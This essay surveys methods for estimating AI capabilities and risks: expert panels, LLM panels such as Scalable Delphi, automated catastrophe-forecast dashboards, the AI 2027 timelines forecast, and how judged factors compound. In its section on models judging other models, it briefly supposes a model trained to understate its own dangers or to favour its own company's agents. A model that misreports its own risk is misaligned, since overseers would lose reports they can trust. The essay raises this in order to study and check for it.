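Forecasts of AI have not always been too slow. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress to be faster than it was. Since 2022, forecasters have underestimated benchmark progress more often than they have overestimated it. However, adjusting today's forecasts upwards assumes that panels have not already learned from their mistakes, and the 2025 survey suggests that some groups had.

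An expert could also foresee a government's action but still score badly because of how the question was worded. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

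### Individual and shared errors

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation of the participants' scores. Individuals did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. The median probably did slightly better than that rule, but it did not beat one that extended the existing trend. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen. Still, organisers can easily calculate a trend forecast and publish it beside the panel's estimate, so readers can see what the experts' judgement has added.

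Participants shared several of the largest errors, so averaging their forecasts could not remove them. An outdated figure in the survey partly explains the error in the revenue forecast. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same growth to the correct figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion and removed roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. A careful check of the background material could have caught the outdated figure.

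Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. If the two parts have equal variance, an equal-weight linear pool has a standard deviation about 1.4 times (√2) that of a typical expert. This wider distribution still does not account for an error that all the experts share.

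It is also hard to know in advance whether superforecasters or specialists will be more accurate. Superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial better, but specialists were closer on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's resolved questions. A mixed panel is a sensible precaution when organisers have no track record on similar questions.

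A forecaster's short-term record may not help in judging their estimates of the largest risks. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term threats to humanity. Using the resolved questions as seed questions to give accurate forecasters more weight would probably have changed the panel's long-term estimates little, and nobody could have said whether the change was an improvement.

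## Can language models take the place of the human panel?

Expert panels are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. SaferAI convened a human panel for only one of its nine cyber scenarios, and some of the panel's answers suggested fatigue. Panel results also go out of date as new evidence arrives, and there is rarely money to bring the experts back.

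Some researchers have therefore tried LLM panels, in which instances of a large language model (LLM) answer the questions in place of human experts. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware elicitation with five instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which took five minutes and cost $1.69. At that price an analyst could afford to estimate every number in a large risk model, but the estimates are only useful if they are about as good as a human panel's.

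### How Scalable Delphi works

Scalable Delphi replaces the experts and the facilitator with language models. The organisers write the question and collect the evidence. For the malware question, the evidence was the description of a hacking exercise and the 25% baseline. They give the question and evidence to five instances of the same model, along with a different persona for each, which is a short description of an expert whose point of view it should take. The cybersecurity personas were a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

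Each instance returns a best estimate and written reasons, usually with a plausible range. Another instance, acting as mediator, summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without revealing who gave which. The panellists then revise or confirm their answers, and the organisers pool them. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for most single numbers, the median when the answers are skewed, and an equal-weight linear pool when each panellist has given quantiles.

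The organisers can also rerun the whole procedure with one thing changed, such as the wording of the question or a piece of evidence, because new instances of a model start with no record of the earlier answers. People would remember their earlier answers and might stay close to them.

### Testing estimates that nobody can check

No test can show directly that an estimate of the gang's chance of success is right, so Lorenz and Fritz look for failures that would rule out using an LLM panel. The panel has to be accurate on similar quantities with known values, and its estimates have to improve when it receives relevant evidence. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with human panels and sensible reasoning only as supporting evidence, because human experts can be wrong and an estimate can be wrong even when the argument given for it is sensible.

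To test accuracy, they used published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks: BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, which asks AI agents to write working exploits for 1,507 known software flaws. They hid one agent's score, showed the panel the other scores with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the missing one. These are the results for GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with errors in percentage points:

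| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores | Average error | Error from guessing the average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95 to 0.97 | 5.7 to 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 to 0.98 | 4.5 to 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 to 0.93 | 4.9 to 5.6 | 16.7 |

The BountyBench correlation is less impressive than it looks. The benchmark scores finding, exploiting and repairing flaws separately, and agents of that time did far better at repairing flaws than at finding them. Anyone who knew this could get a high correlation without knowing which agent was better. Within each kind of task, where that knowledge doesn't help, the correlation was 0.71.

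Memorised answers probably don't explain the results. BountyBench and CyberGym came out after the training data for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 ended. Some Cybench results were older, so Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to state the Cybench scores without seeing any other scores. Their errors rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1.

The panels also passed the test of sensitivity to evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Negative values are unsurprising because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores. Most of the improvement came from naming the agents, and naming the benchmark alone made little difference.

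The importance of the agents' names supports the objection that predicting a benchmark score is much easier than estimating an attacker's success. In one example, a panellist saw the scores of two Claude models and o3-mini, judged that the older model GPT-4o would fall below the Claude models and above o3-mini, and chose a number in between. There is no such list of scores for criminal gangs. The test shows that the models can place an AI system among others they know about, which is useful for filling gaps in a table of results, but not that they can judge how much a benchmark score raises the chance of a real attack.

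The largest deviation on CyberGym occurred when the hidden agent outperformed every agent the panel could see. Risk estimates often concern this kind of case, where the model is more capable than any that exists.

Lorenz and Fritz accept that their tests offer only partial validation, but say the same is true of expert elicitation in general. That is a fair reply, since a human expert's skill on seed questions may not carry over to the target either. But organisers could set a harder test by asking an LLM panel to predict the results of an uplift trial before publication, as the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to do for the laboratory trial with 153 novices. That would test judgement about what people achieve with AI, which is much closer to the malware question.

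The benchmark test also leaves out the discussion. The panellists answered once and Lorenz and Fritz averaged their estimates, so the correlations above are evidence for asking a model five times with different personas. The test does not show whether the mediator and the second round make estimates more accurate.

### Three human studies repeated

Lorenz and Fritz repeated three human elicitations with language models, running both rounds, but those studies have no known answers. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of human group A by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6, so GPT-5.1 differed from group B by at least 11.6 points on average. But group A had only three members by the end, and agreeing with one of two groups that disagree doesn't make an estimate more likely to be right. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates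 than either group.

In the ransomware study, the LLM panels' probabilities were close to the human medians, but their estimates of quantities were sometimes very different. These are the medians for an AI system able to solve the hardest benchmark task:

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

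Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attacks a year for the human experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. An analyst who chose Opus 4.1 instead of GPT-5.1 would estimate about 19 times as many attacks from the same questions and personas.

The panels also disagreed about the average ransom, which Lorenz and Fritz traced to an ambiguous question. The experts' worksheet listed a 30% payment rate and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay, but the question asked for the mean ransom across all successful attacks. Four of the five panellists on each LLM panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000, as intended. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that the question covered only victims who pay, every LLM panellist's estimate for the easiest task was within 6% of $550,000.

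The mediator made this problem worse. One Opus 4.1 panellist had started from the intended figure and estimated $575,000. After a summary described one estimate as "notably higher", the panellist lowered its answer to $275,000 because its estimate was an outlier. Its GPT-5.1 counterpart kept its estimate and wrote that the others might be including the chance of payment. Pressure to conform, which Sackman criticised in human Delphi panels, can therefore also affect language models, even though they have no careers or reputations to protect.

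The written reasons can also leave out what shaped an estimate. The $165,000 starting point appeared in Opus 4.1's reasoning traces, the working text a model produces before it answers, but not in the reasons it gave the mediator. In a wider analysis, Lorenz and Fritz had another model label 1,862 human and LLM rationales for 11 patterns, such as naming a technical limit or taking the attacker's side. These patterns explained only about 2% of the variation in estimates beyond what the panel and the question already explained, so a convincing rationale is little evidence that the estimate is right.

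Correcting the question was reasonable, but Lorenz and Fritz looked for a misreading because the human answers were so different from the models'. Organisers who use only an LLM panel will not have human answers to compare. As a precaution, they could run the same question on several models and read the traces wherever the answers form separate groups. This would also be an inexpensive way to find ambiguities before giving the question to a human panel.

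The remaining study was a 2019 elicitation on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under high warming, both LLM panels gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human panel's 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations made after 2018, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. They do not claim that the fall was the right size. Estimates need to respond to new evidence, but they can still move much too far in the right direction.

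### Five personas, but perhaps only one opinion

Human panels are useful partly because their members make different mistakes. If each panellist's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of ρ, the error of an average of k answers has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If each panellist's estimate has a typical error of σ and the errors are independent, averaging five estimates reduces the typical error to 0.45σ. If the correlation ρ between any two panellists' errors is 0.9, averaging five estimates reduces it only to 0.96σ, and averaging a hundred would reduce it only to 0.95σ.

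Giving a model different personas seems to do little to make its answers independent. In the repeated ransomware study, first-round estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while those from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz also replaced the five specialists in the malware study with five identical "superforecaster" personas, which changed the estimates by only 2 to 3 points. A panel of several models is therefore likely to be more informative than one model with several personas. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, because the final spread is too narrow.

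The SaferAI researchers faced the same problem in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which Fritz co-wrote. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, who produced the thousands of estimates their scenarios needed. They asked for only one round because a second had made little difference in early trials. They then compared this panel with the nine human experts on the ransomware scenario. The LLM probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the quantities were up to 70% lower. This made the estimated increase in total damage much smaller, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also varied less than the human ones.

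Some LLM estimates fell as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. They should not have, because the question stated that the system could also solve all the easier tasks. The researchers suggest that the estimates may have reflected how relevant the specific task was to the attack, or that the model's assessment of difficulty may have been more accurate than their ranking. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers.

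Sonnet 4.5's estimates of quantities were lower than the human answers, while those of Opus 4.1, from the same company, were far higher. The models were tested in separate studies with different prompts, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference. But an analyst can't correct LLM estimates by a fixed factor if they are too low in one study and too high in another.

Models from different companies can also share errors. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to estimate 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs, which the researchers had calculated from raw data. On questions about percentages in an American health survey, the models' median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40.3%. Averaging the models' answers would have left most of this error.

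The models were also badly overconfident. Their 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings, and more time to reason did not consistently help. Lorenz and Fritz's panellists did better on benchmark scores, with plausible ranges that contained the true value 39% to 80% of the time. Those ranges had no stated confidence level, so they cannot strictly be called miscalibrated, but a user who treated them as 90% intervals would be wrong far too often. By comparison, human experts' 80% intervals contain the true value about two-thirds of the time.

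Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the overconfidence with conformal prediction. They set aside 30% of the questions and, for each one, divided the model's error by the width of its interval. They then found the value that about 95% of these ratios did not exceed, and multiplied each remaining interval's width by it to get how far the new interval should extend on each side of the best guess. For example, if the value is 2 and the model's best guess is 25 with an interval from 20 to 30, the width is 10, so the new interval extends 20 on each side, from 5 to 45. As with seed questions, the correction is only reliable if the target resembles the set-aside questions.

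Seed questions are at least much easier to use with models, which can answer hundreds without getting tired. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied weights in the style of Cooke's classical model to a panel of different LLMs. Equal weights worked well when all the models were strong but became fragile when the panel included unreliable ones. Calculating weights separately for each subject made it possible to reduce a model's influence only in the subjects where it did badly. This weighting protects a panel from its weakest models but doesn't correct mistakes that the models share.

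### Estimating engineers' hours

LLM panels have also produced published estimates of working time. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It had three models from different companies estimate how long each accepted change would have taken one experienced engineer without AI, took the median, and added up each contributor's estimated hours for each day.

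In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days had more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI calls this an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would not have written all the same code.

The three models' estimates ranked the changes by length in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates were half the true time, the headline share of days with 24 hours of work would be 25% instead of 8%, because about 25% of days had at least 12 estimated hours. The increase over time is more reliable than the level. The share of days with at least 12 estimated hours rose from 7% in late 2025 to 25% in the spring of 2026, and a constant error in scale could not produce that rise.

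In earlier work by METR, similar LLM estimates were within a factor of 2 to 3 of human estimates. Epoch AI warns that this check doesn't apply directly to its own numbers, because METR's models were given full records of the agents' work, while Epoch AI's were given only the resulting code and its description. METR's comparison also didn't test accuracy against measured times, because the human figures were themselves estimates.

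The method could be adapted to estimate the memory factor. Epoch AI's prompt describes an engineer who already knows the codebase. Organisers could also ask the same models how long the same changes would take an equally skilled newcomer, then take the ratio of the two estimates. If a model overestimates both times by the same proportion, the error cancels. The ratio would still depend on how well the model estimates the time saved by knowing the codebase, and the four METR tasks with times for both maintainers and contractors are too few to test that.

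### Forecasting catastrophes every week

The Forecasting Research Institute has gone further and automated a series of risk estimates. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched in September, is a public dashboard of forecasts by four leading models. Each week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and the dashboard shows the unweighted median. The institute presents the method as a supplement to human elicitation.

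The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with answers from its human expert panel to a similar question. Both concern a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

| | Four models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The individual models' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Each model's estimate of the probability by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 under the assumption that the best AI system in six months would be more capable than the model had forecast.

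The main argument for trusting these numbers is the models' forecasting record. In July 2026, a model reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of short-term forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity means the two are statistically indistinguishable. But the dashboard's questions are about much more distant dates and far rarer outcomes.

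Many risk questions are also conditional, like the malware question, which asks what would happen if a model could solve a certain exercise. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers think models are still worse at such questions than the best superforecasters, but expect gradual improvement. A good ForecastBench score is therefore only limited evidence that a language model can fill in a risk model.

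Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees an advantage in the dashboard's forecasts of smaller losses, because people can observe those losses and they might tell us something about the larger risks. If the models were wrong about the smaller losses, that would certainly be a bad sign. But accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence about the larger risks, because in the 2022 tournament people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term threats.

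AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that probabilities of human extinction from AI don't come from any validated model or method. The essay does not object to numerical forecasts in general, and one of its writers advises the institute's human panel. Automation doesn't answer this objection. Running four models every week makes the forecasts more frequent and their sources easier to inspect, but it cannot supply the missing record of past catastrophes.

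### Can a model judge other models?

In most of these cases, a language model is estimating what language models can do. It might overrate them because its training data contain many ambitious claims about AI, or underrate them because the data describe older, weaker systems. A developer could also train a model, perhaps unintentionally, to understate its own dangers. The same concern applies to Anthropic's use of its own models to rate how much of its research those models lead.

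Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 differed from the human experts in opposite directions, so the evidence so far doesn't show a consistent bias. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both been too cautious about AI progress every year. If models have learned this caution from human writing, replacing people with models will not remove it.

Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark data would allow a direct check for favouritism, because GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both estimated the scores of agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If each panel overestimated its own company's agents more than the other panel did, organisers would have a reason not to let a model rate agents built on its own company's models. To check for bias in estimates of danger rather than skill, they could ask two versions of the malware question, one in which the gang has an AI system and one in which it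 has a human assistant who can solve the same exercises. A large difference between the answers would not prove bias, since an AI system can work faster and a person can understand the gang's situation better, but the panellists would have to explain the difference by pointing to such advantages.

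## When can a panel's estimate fill a gap in a capability evaluation?

A company that has trained a new model has to decide whether to release it, even if nobody has measured how much the model would help a criminal gang. Supporters of expert elicitation argue that the people deciding will rely on some belief about the size of that effect anyway, and that nobody else can examine the belief if no panel writes an estimate down.

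Jackson and colleagues make a similar argument about catastrophes. Researchers can't show that a risk model is accurate without comparing it to real outcomes, but the model exists to help people avoid those outcomes. They write that the model's purpose is to support reasonable decisions under uncertainty, not to predict the future perfectly.

Since the 1970s, nuclear regulators have used expert estimates of accidents that had never happened. Carpenter (*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. He thinks it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

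None of this proves that a panel's number is right. Deciding about a release requires some judgement, but a company that doesn't know the risk can also delay the release or limit access until somebody runs a test. The nuclear precedent shows that regulators can work with elicited numbers, but not that the numbers were accurate, and reactor engineers could at least specify most of the ways a plant might fail. The argument for writing estimates down is stronger because even when the estimates are wrong, other people can find the mistakes. But readers may trust a published number more than the guess it replaced.

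### Is an estimate of a capability a measurement?

Critics object that a panel reports what people believe about a system, which may have little to do with what the system can do. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) explain what a real measurement would require. They regard a capability as a disposition, a stable property that can be observed only under certain conditions. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough. To measure fragility, an experimenter varies the force and records how often such glasses break.

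To measure an AI capability, an evaluator similarly has to propose which features of a task make it difficult, measure those features independently, and then vary them and record how the chance of success changes. The result is the function

p(v | π, θ),

where v is the behaviour, π the features of the task and its context, and θ the properties of the system. For arithmetic, π might include the number of digits. For cyberattacks, it might include how many software flaws an attacker has to exploit in sequence.

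A panel gives its estimates without running the experiment. The malware panel produced a curve that looks like this function, with the difficulty of a hacking exercise as π and the gang's success as v, but every point on it was a judgement rather than an observation, and adding more experts would not change that.

The same argument counts against the usual alternatives. Voudouris and colleagues say that an average benchmark score doesn't measure a capability either, because it doesn't show why the system fails. Attempts to provoke harmful behaviour cover only a few contrived situations. The argument therefore gives an evaluator no reason to prefer a benchmark score to a panel's estimate when neither measures the target quantity.

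Evaluators could study behaviour that is too dangerous to test by testing a model on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones and extrapolating from the results. Engineers do something similar when they infer a material's strength from how it behaves under safe loads. The hard part is finding features that both kinds of task share. A panel of chemists or security specialists could propose which features matter, and the evaluator could check their proposals on the harmless tasks.

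Another objection is that the target quantity may not be well defined. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning a scale on which one more unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Someone who answers 6 out of 10 mathematics questions correctly is probably better at mathematics than someone who answers 4, but not "50% better". Time horizons don't solve the problem. According to the essay, if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

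Organisers have good reason not to ask a panel how much more capable a model would be with lasting memory, because no experiment could settle the answer. They can still ask about hours, dollars or numbers of successful attacks. The memory factor is a ratio of two durations, so it is well defined once the organisers have specified the task, the people and the kind of memory. The same problem returns if someone takes a factor of 2 to mean that memory makes a programmer twice as good.

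Experts also have no experience of systems that don't exist yet. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would improve at coding and then at AI development until they could work autonomously. Their predictions diverged beyond that point, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. A panel's estimate for that period would therefore depend heavily on whom the organisers invited.

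A panel's estimate would also depend on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

Lack of experience matters less for questions about current systems. A panel estimating how long newcomers need for a 10-hour change can draw on cases its members have seen, whereas nobody has seen an AI system that outperforms a company's best engineers at everything they do. Even so, experience doesn't guarantee a good estimate, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged the effect of tools they had just used.

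### The "benchmarks and gaps" forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) wrote *Timelines Forecast* for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. They tried to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would complete tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

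No benchmark tests whether an AI is a superhuman coder, so one of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods started from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and added estimates for everything it leaves out. They treated the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve with eight hours per task. They listed seven gaps between an AI system with that score and a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate it would take to cross each one. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same, and their answers were pooled.

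These are the medians, with 80% intervals in brackets:

| Gap | What the AI system must also be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long projects 80% of the time | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Work with more than 500,000 lines of code | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
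| Parallel projects | Handle several connected codebases | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies do | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Run in large numbers at 30 times human speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
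| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

A simulation drew a value for each gap and added the values. It assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, so crossing the gaps would take fewer calendar months than the sums. The median arrival date was 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

The format of the estimates affected the results. For the feedback gap, Jurkovic first calculated 12 to 24 months, then assumed that earlier progress would already have covered about half of it, leaving 6 to 12. This range is consistent with METR's finding that, on tasks longer than an hour, AI performance on "messier" tasks was about seven months behind performance on tidier ones. But the median in the table is 3 months, because the model set every such median to the geometric mean of the two bounds,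 and Jurkovic had chosen bounds of 0.5 and 18. The four-step question avoids this problem by asking for a best guess separately from the bounds.

#### Criticism and replies

FutureSearch's forecasters roughly accepted the date for saturating RE-Bench and disagreed mainly about what would happen afterward. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* adds that METR's tasks compare AI with competent people rather than with the best engineer at a leading company, so the trend could overstate progress towards a superhuman coder.

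*Comments on AI 2027* argues more generally that people are bad at predicting which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the original ones. A reply argues that it was usually clearer that solving earlier benchmarks would leave AI far from superhuman coding, but concedes that people once made this mistake about chess. The forecast allows for overlooked gaps, but that allowance is only 13% of Lifland's total and 20% of FutureSearch's, and hardly any data show whether it is large enough.

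A computational physicist who read the published code found that the simulation never used the curve the forecasters had fitted to past RE-Bench scores. The forecasters had instead set the saturation dates by judgement. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those judgements and agreed that the write-up should have made this clearer. The forecasters paid the physicist $500 for pointing out this and other problems.

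They still disagreed about the approach itself. The critic thought a complicated model built on so little data could easily reproduce its makers' expectations. Lifland answered that leaving out important factors for lack of data would make the forecast worse, and that others can improve on an imperfect model once it is published. Both points seem right. The forecast is best read as a detailed account of what several informed people expected, which is weaker evidence than a trend that continues without their adjustments.

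Corrections to the model and the reasoning changed the results considerably:

- In May 2025, Lifland revised the model, which moved his median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest single change, worth eight months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research.
- A programming error had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. It affected the median by about nine months.
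- Lifland's 6.9 months for cost and speed rested on a mistake. Correct reasoning would have given about nine months from one set of data and 22 from another.

Publication let outsiders find some of these problems, which is a reason to document estimates. The problems also show that asking careful questions about each gap isn't enough if the formula that combines the answers is wrong.

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic's page gained a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and the AI Futures Project published a replacement model. The new model still needs judgement, but in different places. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it has three ways of estimating when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, and each author decides how much weight to give them.

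The update also estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. At that pace, something the scenario expected after 24 months would take about 27 to 34 months. This is a respectable result for the scenario as a whole, although its own authors did the assessment. The result doesn't show whether the seven estimates were accurate, because when Lifland and Jurkovic made them, no existing benchmark could show when AI had crossed each gap.

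### How judged factors compound

Lifland and Jurkovic added their estimates, but risk models usually multiply them, and uncertainty grows much faster in a product than in a sum. Suppose an analyst multiplies three factors, and the panel is 90% sure that each lies within a factor of 3 of its best guess. For a best guess of 10, the interval runs from 3.3 to 30. Suppose each factor is also lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve.

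If n factors are each uncertain by a factor of k either way, and the logarithms of any two have a correlation of ρ, the product is uncertain by a factor of

k^√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

With three factors and k = 3, this gives:

| Correlation between factors | Product uncertain by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 19 |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 27 |

If the analyst added three equally large quantities instead of multiplying them, the total would be uncertain by a factor of only about 2 for independent quantities and 3 for fully correlated ones.

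Lifland's estimate for the feedback gap is such a product. He first estimated that taking away an AI system's ability to make many attempts and keep the best is equivalent to losing 1 to 18 months of progress. He guessed that this was 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, which means multiplying by 2 to 20. (The write-up has "2 to 10", but only 2 to 20 reproduces his result.) Finally, he multiplied by 10% to 50% because earlier progress would already have covered most of the distance.

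If the three ranges are 80% intervals for independent factors, their product has a median of 6 months and an interval from 0.8 to 45 months, as in the table of gaps. If the factors were fully correlated, the interval would run from 0.2 to 180 months. The model assumed a correlation of 0.7 between different gaps, and applying the same correlation between the factors within this gap would have given an interval from 0.3 to 127 months.

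Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their factors as independent, which they say is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping that malware evade detection. Estimating the correlations is laborious, because a risk model with 5 factors has 10 pairs and one with 10 factors has 45. They see this as a good reason to use few factors.

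Another option is a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which factors influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each factor. It represents dependence directly, but the tables grow quickly. An event that depends on five yes-or-no factors needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination.

### Should the evaluator ask a panel or run an experiment?

An evaluator can often tell whether a panel's estimate can fill a gap by varying the estimated quantity over its plausible range and checking whether the decision changes. If the decision stays the same, the estimate is good enough for that decision, however uncertain it is.

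Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours of a newcomer's work, and a panel estimates that the memory factor for changes of about this length is between 1.3 and 6. Dividing 12 hours by the factor gives a horizon of 2 to 9.2 hours of a maintainer's work. A software company wants to give the model any kind of change that the model would complete at least half the time.

If the changes take a maintainer one hour, the model qualifies at both ends of the range, and the company doesn't need a better estimate. If they take five hours, the model qualifies only if the memory factor is below 2.4. The company then has a reason to time newcomers on changes that take its maintainers five hours. At METR's rates, 20 attempts of 12 hours each would cost between $18,000 and $60,000, so the test is worthwhile only if deciding without it would probably cost more.

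The analyst should also try values somewhat outside the panel's range. Experts' intervals tend to be too narrow, so a decision that would change at a value just outside the range is not safe to rely on.

When several factors are uncertain, the correlation between them can change the decision. Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 5% chance that a model causes more than $100 million of damage in a year. A panel's median estimate of the annual damage, calculated from the three factors described above, is $10 million. The chance of exceeding $100 million is about 2% if the factors are independent and 13% if they are fully correlated. It exceeds the regulator's 5% limit once the correlation is above about 0.23.

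Correlation between the factors also affects how much an experiment reduces uncertainty. If the factors are independent, measuring one of them exactly reduces the uncertainty in the product from a factor of 6.7 to 4.7. If their correlation is 0.7, the same measurement reduces it from a factor of 19 to 3.7, because the result is also evidence about the other two factors. This larger reduction depends on the correlation being real, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation with a lower value.

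The same reasoning can guide research on the gaps in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast. FutureSearch's medians total 32 months more than Lifland's, and the feedback gap accounts for 12 of those months, more than any other gap. Researchers could study it now by giving agents the same projects with and without ready-made tests. The estimates for parallel projects differ by less than a month, so an experiment on that gap would do little to resolve the disagreement.

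Jackson and colleagues also recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis as a partial check on risk models that nobody can compare with outcomes. If a large change in one factor hardly affects the result, an error in that factor matters less. If the ranking of the most important factors stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least consistent, though it can still be wrong.

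### Conditions for using and reporting an estimate

Jackson and colleagues suggest several conditions for using AI risk models in a September 2026 paper that draws on their workshop with 22 experts. Most of these conditions apply equally to a single elicited number. The paper presents many of its points as open questions, and some of its authors helped develop the two methods it compares.

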